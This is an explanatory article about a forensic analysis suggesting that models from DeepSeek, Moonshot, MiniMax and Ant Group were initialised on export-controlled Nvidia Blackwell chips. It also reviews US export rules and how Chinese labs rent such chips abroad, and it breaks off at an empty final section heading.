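# How Chinese AI Labs Could Have Reached Nvidia Blackwell Chips

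## What did DePue find, and what did the finding leave open?

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI models. US export rules require a license to ship its Blackwell generation of chips to China, and nobody has reported such a license. Chinese companies have still kept releasing strong models. US officials and journalists have alleged that at least two of these companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, use Blackwell chips, but they published no technical evidence.

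On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, reported in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* that six models from four Chinese companies carry numerical traces of Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies carry traces of the older Hopper generation. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), MiniMax and Ant Group (which makes the Ling models). All four publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and DePue used only those weights in his analysis.

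### The chips

Hopper and Blackwell are both generations of Nvidia graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video games, but the chips also suit AI because they do many simple calculations at once. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, along with the H800 and H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Blackwell is the next generation.

Blackwell chips come in two kinds of machine. The B200 and B300 usually sit eight to a server, alongside ordinary processors from Intel or AMD. In the GB200 and GB300, Nvidia joins Blackwell GPUs to its own Grace central processor, and usually sells them as a liquid-cooled rack of 72 GPUs wired to work almost as one machine. A full rack is much harder to move unnoticed than an eight-GPU server, which fits on a pallet, because the rack weighs more than a tonne and needs a building with the power and plumbing to run it.

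One Blackwell chip has the computing power of several Hopper chips, so chip counts alone can mislead. Analysts therefore measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), with one H100e equal to the power of one H100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counts one B200 as about 2.5 H100e.

### How the weights keep a trace of the chip

Before training starts, software fills the new model with random-looking numbers. In PyTorch, the software that DePue examined, a generator called Philox computes these numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed with the same settings always gives the same numbers. The GPU splits the job among thousands of threads, which run in parallel. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) gives a simplified example. With 48 threads, the first thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, it fills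 positions 1, 41 and 81. The numbers are the same but their positions differ, so the layout shows how many threads there were.

The thread count in turn gives away the chip, because a large enough job uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores (Nvidia's name for these cores is streaming multiprocessors):

| Chip | Processor cores | Threads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper (H100 in its server version, H200, H800) | 132 | 270,336 |
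| Blackwell B200 and B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell GB200 and GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Training then overwrites most of these starting values, but unevenly. Weights for words that never appeared in training barely change, and the rest remain faintly correlated with their starting values. DePue's program tried seeds and thread counts until it found the combination that best reproduced the surviving pattern, then tested that combination on weights it had left out of the search.

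The search covered roughly 6 trillion combinations, enough that some would match by chance. DePue calculated that the best chance match should reach about 8 sigma (standard deviations above the noise). The six models' best matches ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, too high to be explained by chance.

Two other checks bear on whether the layout means what DePue thinks it means. For 24 models whose developers had publicly said which hardware they used, the method gave the right answer every time. In one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, the method found a 152-core layout, and the model's technical report lists the GB200 for one phase of training. DePue also reran the first step of two of the Chinese models on real chips, and *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports the results. Ordinary PyTorch on a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected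 rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting weights with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of those matched to the last bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. For Kimi K3, only 13 rows had survived training, and a GB200 reproduced all 13.

DePue found that one other chip, the MI300X from Nvidia's competitor AMD, can produce the same layouts when it runs with 148 or 152 of its processing units active. The two makers' chips differ slightly in how they carry out one calculation, which gave DePue a way to tell them apart. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two would disagree on 377 values, and the published weights matched Nvidia in 363 of them and AMD in none. The test could not settle the other five models. DePue considers AMD chips very unlikely for those, but only because a lab would have had to set up a whole cluster of them in an odd way for no obvious reason. Even if a lab had done so, it would change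 little about the export question, since the US also restricts sales of the MI300X to China.

### The six models

| Lab | Latest model before the switch (Hopper) | Model that matches Blackwell | Released | Chip type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | B200/B300 |
| DeepSeek | | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | GB200/GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GB200/GB300 |
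| Moonshot AI | | Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | GB200/GB300 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7, April 2026 | MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | B200/B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | GB200/GB300 |

The six models probably came from five separate training runs, because Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as K3. Unemployment Labs notes that K3.1-Pro may be K3 with further training.

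The table leaves out a hybrid, Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot posted six weeks before K3. It is built on the older Hopper-era weights but contains a small part that matches the B200 or B300. If that reading is right, Moonshot had access to both kinds of Blackwell machine within a few months. DeepSeek had access to both for two models it released in the same month. This could mean several suppliers, or one large supplier with a mixed stock.

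The release dates also limit how late access could have begun. A training run starts by filling in the initial weights, and DePue assumes that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took two to three months to train. For an April release, DeepSeek must have had access to Blackwell chips by about January or February 2026, or earlier if testing and fine-tuning took long. By the same reasoning, Moonshot must have had access to the GB200 or GB300 by about spring.

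DePue found no such switch at other Chinese labs. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba (Qwen), Zhipu (GLM), Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. Meituan, a delivery company that also builds models, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on another type of specialized AI chip, and DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in it. But a Hopper match does not show that a lab used only the chips Nvidia made for China, because the H800 has the same 132 cores as the H100 and the H200, and the method cannot tell them apart. The claim that DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier Kimi models were trained on H800s comes from the labs' own disclosures.

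### How large the runs were

DePue estimated the number of chips behind each run from the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from:

chips ≈ (6 × active parameters × training tokens) ÷ (35% of the chip's top speed × length of the run)

Active parameters are the weights that the model uses for any one token (a word or piece of a word); many recent models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. The 6 comes from a standard rule of thumb that each weight takes about two operations per token to run the model forward and about four to work out how the weight should change. DePue assumed that the run lasted two to three months, or six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The labs have not disclosed enough to determine the actual length, and halving it doubles the number of chips needed. As a check, the same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek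 disclosed 2,048.

| Training run | Blackwell GPUs, best estimate | Range | Cost at $70,000 per GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | $70–105 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | $140–175 million |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | $140–210 million |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | $35–42 million |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | $77–116 million |

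The best estimates total between 6,600 and 9,250 GPUs, or very roughly 16,000 to 23,000 H100 equivalents, and roughly half a billion dollars of hardware.

These are the estimates in the version dated 12 November. Four days later Antipov gave higher ones, also credited to DePue: about 4,500 GPUs for Kimi K3, about 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and about 12,000 for the five runs together, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. Antipov mentions no revision, but the simplest explanation is that DePue changed the estimates in between. The higher figures for K3 and V4-Pro are well within the ranges in the table, so the two versions are largely consistent. Still, the change shows how uncertain the estimates are, and Antipov adds that DePue has little confidence in them.

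The $70,000 figure is also indirect. DePue took it from a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips going into a Malaysian site for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, would cost more than $2.5 billion, or a little over $69,000 each. That is the cost of buying the hardware, and a lab that rents it for a few months could pay much less for the same run. But the table covers only final training runs, not the experiments that come before them, which would add to the cost. DePue thinks the labs' total spending on export-controlled GPUs is likely in the billions.

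### What the fingerprint does not settle

DePue announced the result in stronger terms than the report uses. In a post on X, reproduced in PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), DePue wrote of "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four labs built their newest models on Blackwell. In the report, the evidence "supports, without proving" the inference that the models were trained on Blackwell chips.

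The fingerprint records only what hardware created the starting weights, a step that takes a moment at the beginning of a run that lasts months. A lab could create the weights on one machine and train on another, or on a mixture. Engineers don't usually have a reason to do this, because the training program normally creates the starting weights itself, on the same machines. Training on Blackwell is therefore the natural reading, but the estimates of cluster size depend on it entirely. The weights can't show how many GPUs a lab used, because they reflect the number of cores in each GPU, which is the same whether the lab borrowed one Blackwell or had three thousand. The evidence most firmly establishes that each lab, or someone working for it, had access to at least some Blackwell hardware (setting aside, for all but DeepSeek, the unlikely possibility that the hardware was AMD's).

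The weights also don't show a chip's location, because a GB200 in Malaysia and one in Shenzhen both have 152 cores and would lay out the same numbers in the same order. DePue therefore makes no finding on where the chips were, how the labs got access to them, or whether anyone violated export controls.

### Two routes and two figures

Press coverage offered two explanations for the access. A Chinese lab may rent Blackwell chips in a data center abroad and use them remotely, so the chips never enter China. Or someone may buy the chips while hiding who will use them, then ship them to China.

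Before DePue published, China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), dated 10 November, had already named both smuggling and overseas computing facilities as possible routes. It quoted Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, on why the difference matters. He said Nvidia GPUs could sit in Johor, in southern Malaysia, "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". After DePue's report, Antipov pointed to rented capacity in Southeast Asia, and Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) also raised overseas data centers as a possible route. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* left both possibilities open and called it an open secret that Blackwell chips reach China "whether physically or virtually".

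Coverage also attached an Epoch AI estimate to each route. For renting, the figure was about 275,000 Nvidia AI chips imported by Malaysia. For hidden buyers, it was about 2 million chips that reached China. The best estimates for DePue's five runs come to 2 or 3 percent of the Malaysian imports and less than half a percent of the 2 million. Even if only one in ten of the chips in Malaysia were a Blackwell, there would be enough for all five runs about three times over. If the Epoch AI estimates are taken at face value, either route could easily have supplied the runs, so the size of the flows cannot show which one a given lab used.

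## What did US rules allow Chinese companies to do when these models were made?

Between early 2025 and October 2026, a Chinese lab could generally use Blackwell chips without breaking US export rules if it rented them abroad from a non-Chinese owner. The rules required a US license to ship the chips to China, directly or through a third country, or to sell them to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. For about a year, however, it was unclear whether the US government was enforcing the requirement for foreign subsidiaries.

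The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), they apply to chips with a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the chip's performance is also high enough relative to its area. The score is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A B200 does about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 36,000. The rules also cover servers that contain chips that meet these thresholds.

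### Shipping chips to China

A company needs a license to export a Blackwell chip to China, and BIS starts from a presumption that it will refuse. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for some older chips, but not for Blackwell.

The license requirement still applies after a chip leaves the United States. It covers re-exports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, in which a chip gets a new user or a new use without crossing a border. It also covers chips made abroad with US technology, including Nvidia's, which are made largely in Taiwan. A company in Malaysia that sends a B200 to Shenzhen therefore needs the same license as a company shipping it from California.

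In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* set a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. From then until November 2026, a seller could ship Blackwell chips to a non-Chinese company in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia without a license, so no US official had to review the order in advance. That shipment would look like any other sale to Southeast Asia, but the buyer would break the law by sending the chips on to China without a license, and so would a seller who knew of the plan.

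### Selling to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad

Since 17 November 2023, a BIS rule has required sellers to get a license before supplying advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself is. If the rules considered only a chip's destination, a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Singapore and buy there. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* lists the change among several measures against circumvention. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) therefore advises sellers to check a customer's whole corporate structure.

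The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into a new section of the regulations, as part of its worldwide license requirement. Four months later, BIS said it would not enforce the new rule, which left it unclear whether the older requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies still applied. A year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that it did, because the requirement dated from 2023 and the decision not to enforce covered only what the AI Diffusion Rule had added.

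Critics describe the same events differently. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the Commerce Department had itself created an opening for Chinese companies abroad in May 2025. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favors tighter controls, went further, arguing that the department had "belatedly acknowledged" letting Chinese firms buy without a license for over a year. The guidance contains no such admission and treats the requirement as continuous since 2023. Still, BIS had moved the requirement into the section it then said it would not enforce, so exporters had reason to be unsure whether it still applied. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also reports that it was unclear after May 2025 which parts of the old rule remained valid.

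BIS also told "bona fide" data center operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), this covers data centers that may have received chips without a valid license. A Chinese subsidiary that bought Blackwell servers in December 2025, for example, could therefore probably have kept using them after the guidance, although BIS did not promise to overlook the original sale.

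Most of the models in DePue's study date from the year when the rules were unclear. Going by their release dates, DeepSeek and Moonshot must both have had Blackwell access before the guidance came out. MiniMax released M3 in June, so its training almost certainly started before the guidance too. Only Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash, released in October, could easily have started training afterward, and Ant could still have used chips bought earlier. If any of these labs got its chips through a foreign subsidiary, the subsidiary may well have bought them when sellers could most plausibly say they thought no license was necessary. According to NTD, it is unclear how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought that year.

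The headquarters test also depends on knowing who controls a company. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) discusses Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company that bought Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and others. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and New York Times reporters who visited its Singapore office heard that most of its directors were in China. Grunewald thinks these ties make Megaspeed look like a Chinese company, or Alibaba look like the real owner of the servers. However, the loan does not make Alibaba Megaspeed's parent company, and having directors in China does not by itself put Megaspeed's headquarters there.

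Separate restrictions apply to companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies that generally need a license to receive US goods, software or technology. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended those restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The extension lasted six weeks. As Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) explains, the US then suspended it for a year in a trade deal under which China suspended its new export controls on rare earths. So for most of the period, a listed company's unlisted subsidiary could avoid the list's restrictions, but the headquarters rule for advanced chips still applied if its ultimate parent was in China.

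### Renting chips abroad

Renting was legal because BIS did not count it as an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Under that opinion, the export rules do not cover providing computing capacity over a network. BIS had long taken a similar view of software. A US company could let foreigners use a program on its servers, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. A lab in Shenzhen that rents a B200 in Malaysia sends in its data and training program and gets back a trained model, while the chip stays in Malaysia.

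That opinion covered renting the chips, but someone still had to buy and install them. According to Grunewald, renting was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. A Malaysian company with a Malaysian parent could buy B200s without a license and rent them to DeepSeek. If the Malaysian company were instead a subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company, its supplier would have needed a license to sell it the chips.

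Some limits still applied to renting. In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that a supplier might need a license if it knew that someone would use its chips to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction on behalf of a party in China. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training. BIS had gone further in the AI Diffusion Rule, which listed providing computing services to help a Chinese-headquartered company train certain advanced models as a warning sign, but it never enforced that rule.

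Under the reasoning of the 2009 opinion, the Entity List did not bar renting out computing time alone, because the list restricts the supply of goods, software and technology, and computing time is none of these. A provider could still violate the restrictions if it also sent the customer controlled software or technology. The Treasury Department's sanctions are broader, because they can bar American companies from providing any services to the people and companies they name. A lab on neither list, with no known military or weapons purpose, could generally rent Blackwell chips legally from a non-Chinese owner.

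Lawyers could still argue about particular deals. In November 2026, after all six models were out, BIS restricted large-scale renting to Chinese companies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests the old controls had not already covered ordinary renting. But Morrison Foerster notes that the same document makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. Lawyers might also dispute the word "for" in the May guidance, which requires a license when chips are "for" a company headquartered in China. A prosecutor might try to apply that to servers that a Malaysian company bought only because a Chinese lab had already agreed to rent all of them. The 2009 opinion would be a strong defense, at least if the Malaysian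 company really owned and controlled the machines.

### The chips China could import legally

Chinese companies could also import some Nvidia chips legally, but these belonged to the Hopper generation. Nvidia designed one of them, the H20, to stay below the speed thresholds. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it would need a license for the H20 anyway, which stopped sales. That summer the government agreed to license the chip in exchange for 15% of the revenue, but by then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying it. The Congressional Research Service has questioned whether the government can legally take a share of the revenue, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a separate law forbids BIS to charge fees for licenses.

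On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the faster H200 to approved customers in China, in exchange for 25% of the revenue. Five weeks later, BIS changed its review policy for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) include testing by an independent laboratory before each shipment leaves the United States and checks by the recipient to keep out unauthorized remote users. The exporter must also give BIS a list of remote users in China and seven other places. When BIS set these conditions for H200 sales to China, a company in Malaysia could buy Blackwell chips and rent them out without a license.

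BIS licensed far more chips than arrived in China. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls, published license records. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists some of the approved buyers: Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). The total includes AMD chips as well as Nvidia's, so it is not the number of H200s approved, let alone the number delivered.

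Deliveries of H200s to China started late. On 24 February 2026, a Commerce Department official told the same committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any there, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported. The license records still listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped" on 11 May, according to Inquisitr. In July, Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few". By November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

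Grunewald estimated on 11 November that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China, less than 5% of the number licensed. That may be too low, because six days later Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from H200 and related chip sales in China. Spread over 40,000 chips, that would be $60,000 each, which seems too much for an H200 when DePue's cost estimate uses $70,000 for a much more powerful Blackwell. Either more H200s arrived than Grunewald thought, or much of the revenue came from other products. Even at $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 H200s, less than a tenth of the number licensed.

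Beijing is probably responsible for much of the gap between chips approved and chips shipped. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst quoted by Inquisitr, said sales were limited because the Chinese government had not authorized imports. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China* suggested in February that Beijing was now the one refusing. The timing fits, since BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of chips by May but Kessler still counted very few shipments in July. FDD argues that China is buying time for a fuller transition to its own chips. But American conditions may also have slowed deliveries. Nvidia described the approvals as subject to "strict conditions and limited volumes".

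These licenses could not account for the Blackwell fingerprints even if BIS had delivered on every one. They covered the H20 and H200, which are Hopper chips and would not produce the layouts that DePue found. The H200 also came too late for DeepSeek, which must have had Blackwell access by about the time that US officials were still reporting no H200 sales.

### The same 2,000 GPUs, obtained in four ways

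Suppose a lab headquartered in Nanjing wants 2,000 B200s for a three-month training run. That is the low end of DePue's best estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The GPUs fill 250 servers and cost about $140 million. The lab is not on any sanctions list and is training an ordinary commercial model.

| How the lab gets the GPUs | Where they run | Legal position before November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A seller ships them straight to the lab | Nanjing | Illegal without a license, which BIS would be expected to refuse |
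| A Malaysian company buys them and sends them on to the lab | Nanjing | The sale to Malaysia needs no license if the company is the real buyer; sending the chips on to China does |
| The lab's Singapore subsidiary buys them | Malaysia | The seller needs a license, but enforcement was unclear from May 2025 until 31 May 2026 |
| A Malaysian company buys them and rents them to the lab | Malaysia | Generally legal without a license |

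In the first two cases, the lab ends up with $140 million of servers in China, which it can use for years, but it gets no official support from Nvidia, and someone involved has broken US law. In the third case, it owns the servers through its subsidiary but has to run them from abroad. In the fourth, it owns no servers and has to pay again for its next model, but it needs much less money up front and gets the same trained model. The weights would carry the same 148-core layout in every case.

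The third and fourth cases can be hard to tell apart, even from inside the data center. Suppose the Malaysian company rents the servers to the lab for three months and then sells them to the lab's Singapore subsidiary. The sale needs a license because it is an in-country transfer to a company with a Chinese parent, but the servers stay in the same racks and the same engineers in Nanjing keep logging in. An inspector who counted the GPUs would still find all 2,000, and would need the sales contract and the subsidiary's ownership records to detect the change.

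## How does a Chinese lab rent Blackwell chips outside China?

A Chinese lab could rent Blackwell chips from a large cloud company such as Oracle, or from a "neocloud", a newer kind of company whose main business is renting out AI chips. The customers in the largest reported deals are ByteDance and Tencent, which are not among the four labs in DePue's study, but the deals still show how renting works and how many chips it can supply.

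### Who buys the servers and who signs the lease

The best-documented example is Nscale, a British neocloud that had to file documents about its business when it applied in 2026 to list its shares in New York. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) describes one of these documents, a $105 million loan agreement first signed on 12 June 2025. The loan finances 2,304 B200 GPUs at Nscale's data center in Glomfjord, Norway. The agreement also names a contract for cloud services between an Nscale company and Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. of Singapore. Neither the loan agreement nor Nscale's prospectus mentions ByteDance, but the Financial Times identified Spring as a ByteDance subsidiary.

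Nscale owns the GPUs, and Spring only pays to use them, so the license requirement for sales to Chinese-owned companies didn't apply.

This contract covered about as many GPUs as DePue estimates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2,000 to 2,500). It was also most of Nscale's business at the time, with Spring supplying 73% of the company's 2025 revenue, or about $24 million of $33 million, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026).

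A neocloud can sign a customer before it has the money for the chips, then borrow against the GPUs and repay the loan from the rent. Nscale (2026) announced a much larger loan of this kind in February, for $1.4 billion, to buy GPUs for several existing contracts. The customer may also pay part of the rent in advance, so the neocloud can borrow less.

The company that supplies the chips can rent the building that houses them. Nscale owns some of the data centers it uses and rents space for its servers in others. Aolani, a neocloud founded in Singapore, has signed letters of intent to take up 500 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia from the second half of 2027. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reports that Aolani will supply and run the GPUs once the sites are complete.

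Nvidia often sells its chips to a server maker, which builds the machines and sells them to the neocloud. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that its operations, finance and compliance teams clear every cloud partner before the partner can receive its products, even through a server maker (*China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*). A single rental can therefore involve Nvidia, a server maker, a landlord, a lender, a neocloud, the customer's foreign subsidiary and the parent company in China. Only the subsidiary and its parent are Chinese, and they don't buy the chips.

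### What the lab sends and what it controls

The lab has to get its training data to the data center, but this is easy for text. If a lab trains on 30 trillion tokens and stores each as a four-byte number, the whole set is 120 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in a little over a day. A finished model with a trillion weights at two bytes each is 2 terabytes, which takes about half an hour on the same connection. Video takes much more space, and a lab with a lot of it might prefer to ship hard drives.

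Getting the model into China is even less of an obstacle for the four labs in DePue's study, because they publish their weights and anyone in China can download them.

The distance between the lab and the chips has little effect on training, because the GPUs constantly exchange results over cables inside the building. The engineers in China mostly send instructions and read progress reports, so a short delay does little harm. Delay matters more if the lab also uses the rented chips to answer its users' questions, because every question and answer has to travel that distance.

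In a large lease, the customer usually gets whole servers and runs its own software on them. It decides what to train, on which data and for how long. The operator maintains the machines and controls the power and the network connection. It knows who signed the contract and can see how heavily the customer uses the servers, but it wouldn't normally read the customer's files.

The operator also decides what happens to the chips when the lease ends. Aolani has said that its customers don't own the chips or have any claim over them, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. If a contract let the customer take the servers when the lease ended, or left the operator with no real control over them, it would look more like a sale, which would have needed a license.

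### The known deals

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training their newest language models in Southeast Asia. According to TechSpot's summary of the report, the shift began in April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of the H20. The companies signed long leases with non-Chinese data center operators in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. A data center executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers.

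Summaries of the report differ on which chips were used. TechSpot names the H100 and the older A100, while Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) names the H20. TechSpot's version makes more sense, since the main reason to train abroad is to use something better than the H20. Neither summary mentions Blackwell, so the report is good evidence that Chinese companies trained large models on rented chips abroad, but not that those chips were Blackwell. The report also described DeepSeek as an exception, with enough Nvidia chips to keep training in China.

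The evidence on Blackwell comes from individual deals:

| Customer | Operator | Location | Chips | Status when reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance | Nscale | Norway | 2,304 B200 | In use in 2025 |
| ByteDance | Aolani | Malaysia | About 36,000 Blackwell | Planned, March 2026 |
| ByteDance | Not named | Indonesia | Over 7,000 B200 | Under discussion, early 2026 |
| Tencent | Oracle | Southeast Asia | About 100,000, type undisclosed | Five-year lease, signed in 2026 |
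| Tencent | Nscale | Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300 | Agreed but not yet in use, December 2026 |

In March 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the project, that ByteDance and Aolani planned to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, with about 36,000 chips in total. Aolani would buy the systems from Aivres, a server maker, and run them for ByteDance to use, while keeping ownership. The Standard's *Chinas ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips WSJ reports*, which carries Reuters' account, says the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion "if the plan goes through". It also says Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

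Most coverage calls the chips B200s, but Tom's Hardware describes the systems as 500 GB200 racks. That fits the numbers exactly, because 500 racks of 72 GPUs make 36,000. If Tom's Hardware is right, the cluster would match the fingerprints of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Any other GB200 or GB300 system would match them too, so this doesn't connect either model to Aolani.

Investors, including the Singapore venture capital firm K3 Ventures, had set up Aolani in late 2023 under a Cayman Islands holding company. Aolani had leased H100 servers to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025, but it told the Journal that it was operating only about $100 million of hardware. The new systems would cost about 25 times as much. The buyers had reportedly made initial payments, but Tom's Hardware noted that it was unclear who was funding the rest.

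It is also unclear how much of the cluster Aolani has installed. In a September 2026 press release, carried by LiveNews.co.nz as *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure Across Southeast Asia* (2026), the company said it would deploy 22,000 more GPUs in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, for a total of over 48,000. That leaves about 26,000 from earlier projects, well short of the 36,000 for the ByteDance cluster. Some of the 22,000 may belong to that cluster, or the companies may have scaled it back. Either way, the 36,000 is best read as what was planned in March rather than a count of working chips.

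The Decoder reports that ByteDance wanted the cluster's chips for research outside China and for customers around the world, and that it earns about a quarter of its revenue abroad and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. So engineers in China don't use every chip that a Chinese company rents abroad.

Tencent's lease from Oracle is larger still. The Financial Times reported that Tencent would pay about $7 billion over five years, about 30% of it upfront, for 100,000 chips outside China (Dina, 2026, *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*). That is more than ten times as many chips as DePue's best estimate for all five training runs together. The report described the chips as unavailable in China, which would fit Blackwell, but neither company has said which chips they are.

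Tencent's executives said the company would use the computing power first to train larger models, then to run them, and that its cloud business might later rent it out. This suggests how a smaller lab could get access without signing a huge lease. A Chinese cloud company could rent 100,000 chips from Oracle and sublet 2,000 of them to a lab for three months. The lab's name would then appear in the Chinese cloud company's records but perhaps not in Oracle's. Smaller labs have also approached foreign operators directly. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says Moonshot mainly wanted capacity to run its models but also asked about training clusters.

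Chinese developers were already negotiating in January 2026 to rent Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips in data centers in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin GPU in the cloud*. The report says that Chinese developers had already rented Blackwell chips, and that insiders found renting them costly and awkward. DeepSeek must have had Blackwell access by about January or February, and renting was evidently possible by then, though the report doesn't say which developers had done it.

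Demand rose again in the autumn. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report, appeared on 12 November, the same day as DePue's findings. It says that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to secure Nvidia capacity abroad, and that some companies had asked data center operators about reserving it. Smaller AI labs were considering similar steps. They feared that Congress would restrict renting after a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The New York Times had reported that US authorities believed the former executive to be a Chinese intelligence asset, which China denies.

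The Reuters report relies on three unnamed people, only two of whom spoke about the smaller labs. They described discussions and inquiries, not signed leases, and did not name the cloud provider. The report is therefore evidence that Chinese companies saw renting as valuable and at risk, but it can't explain how anyone trained a model released months earlier.

### Price, capacity and data rules

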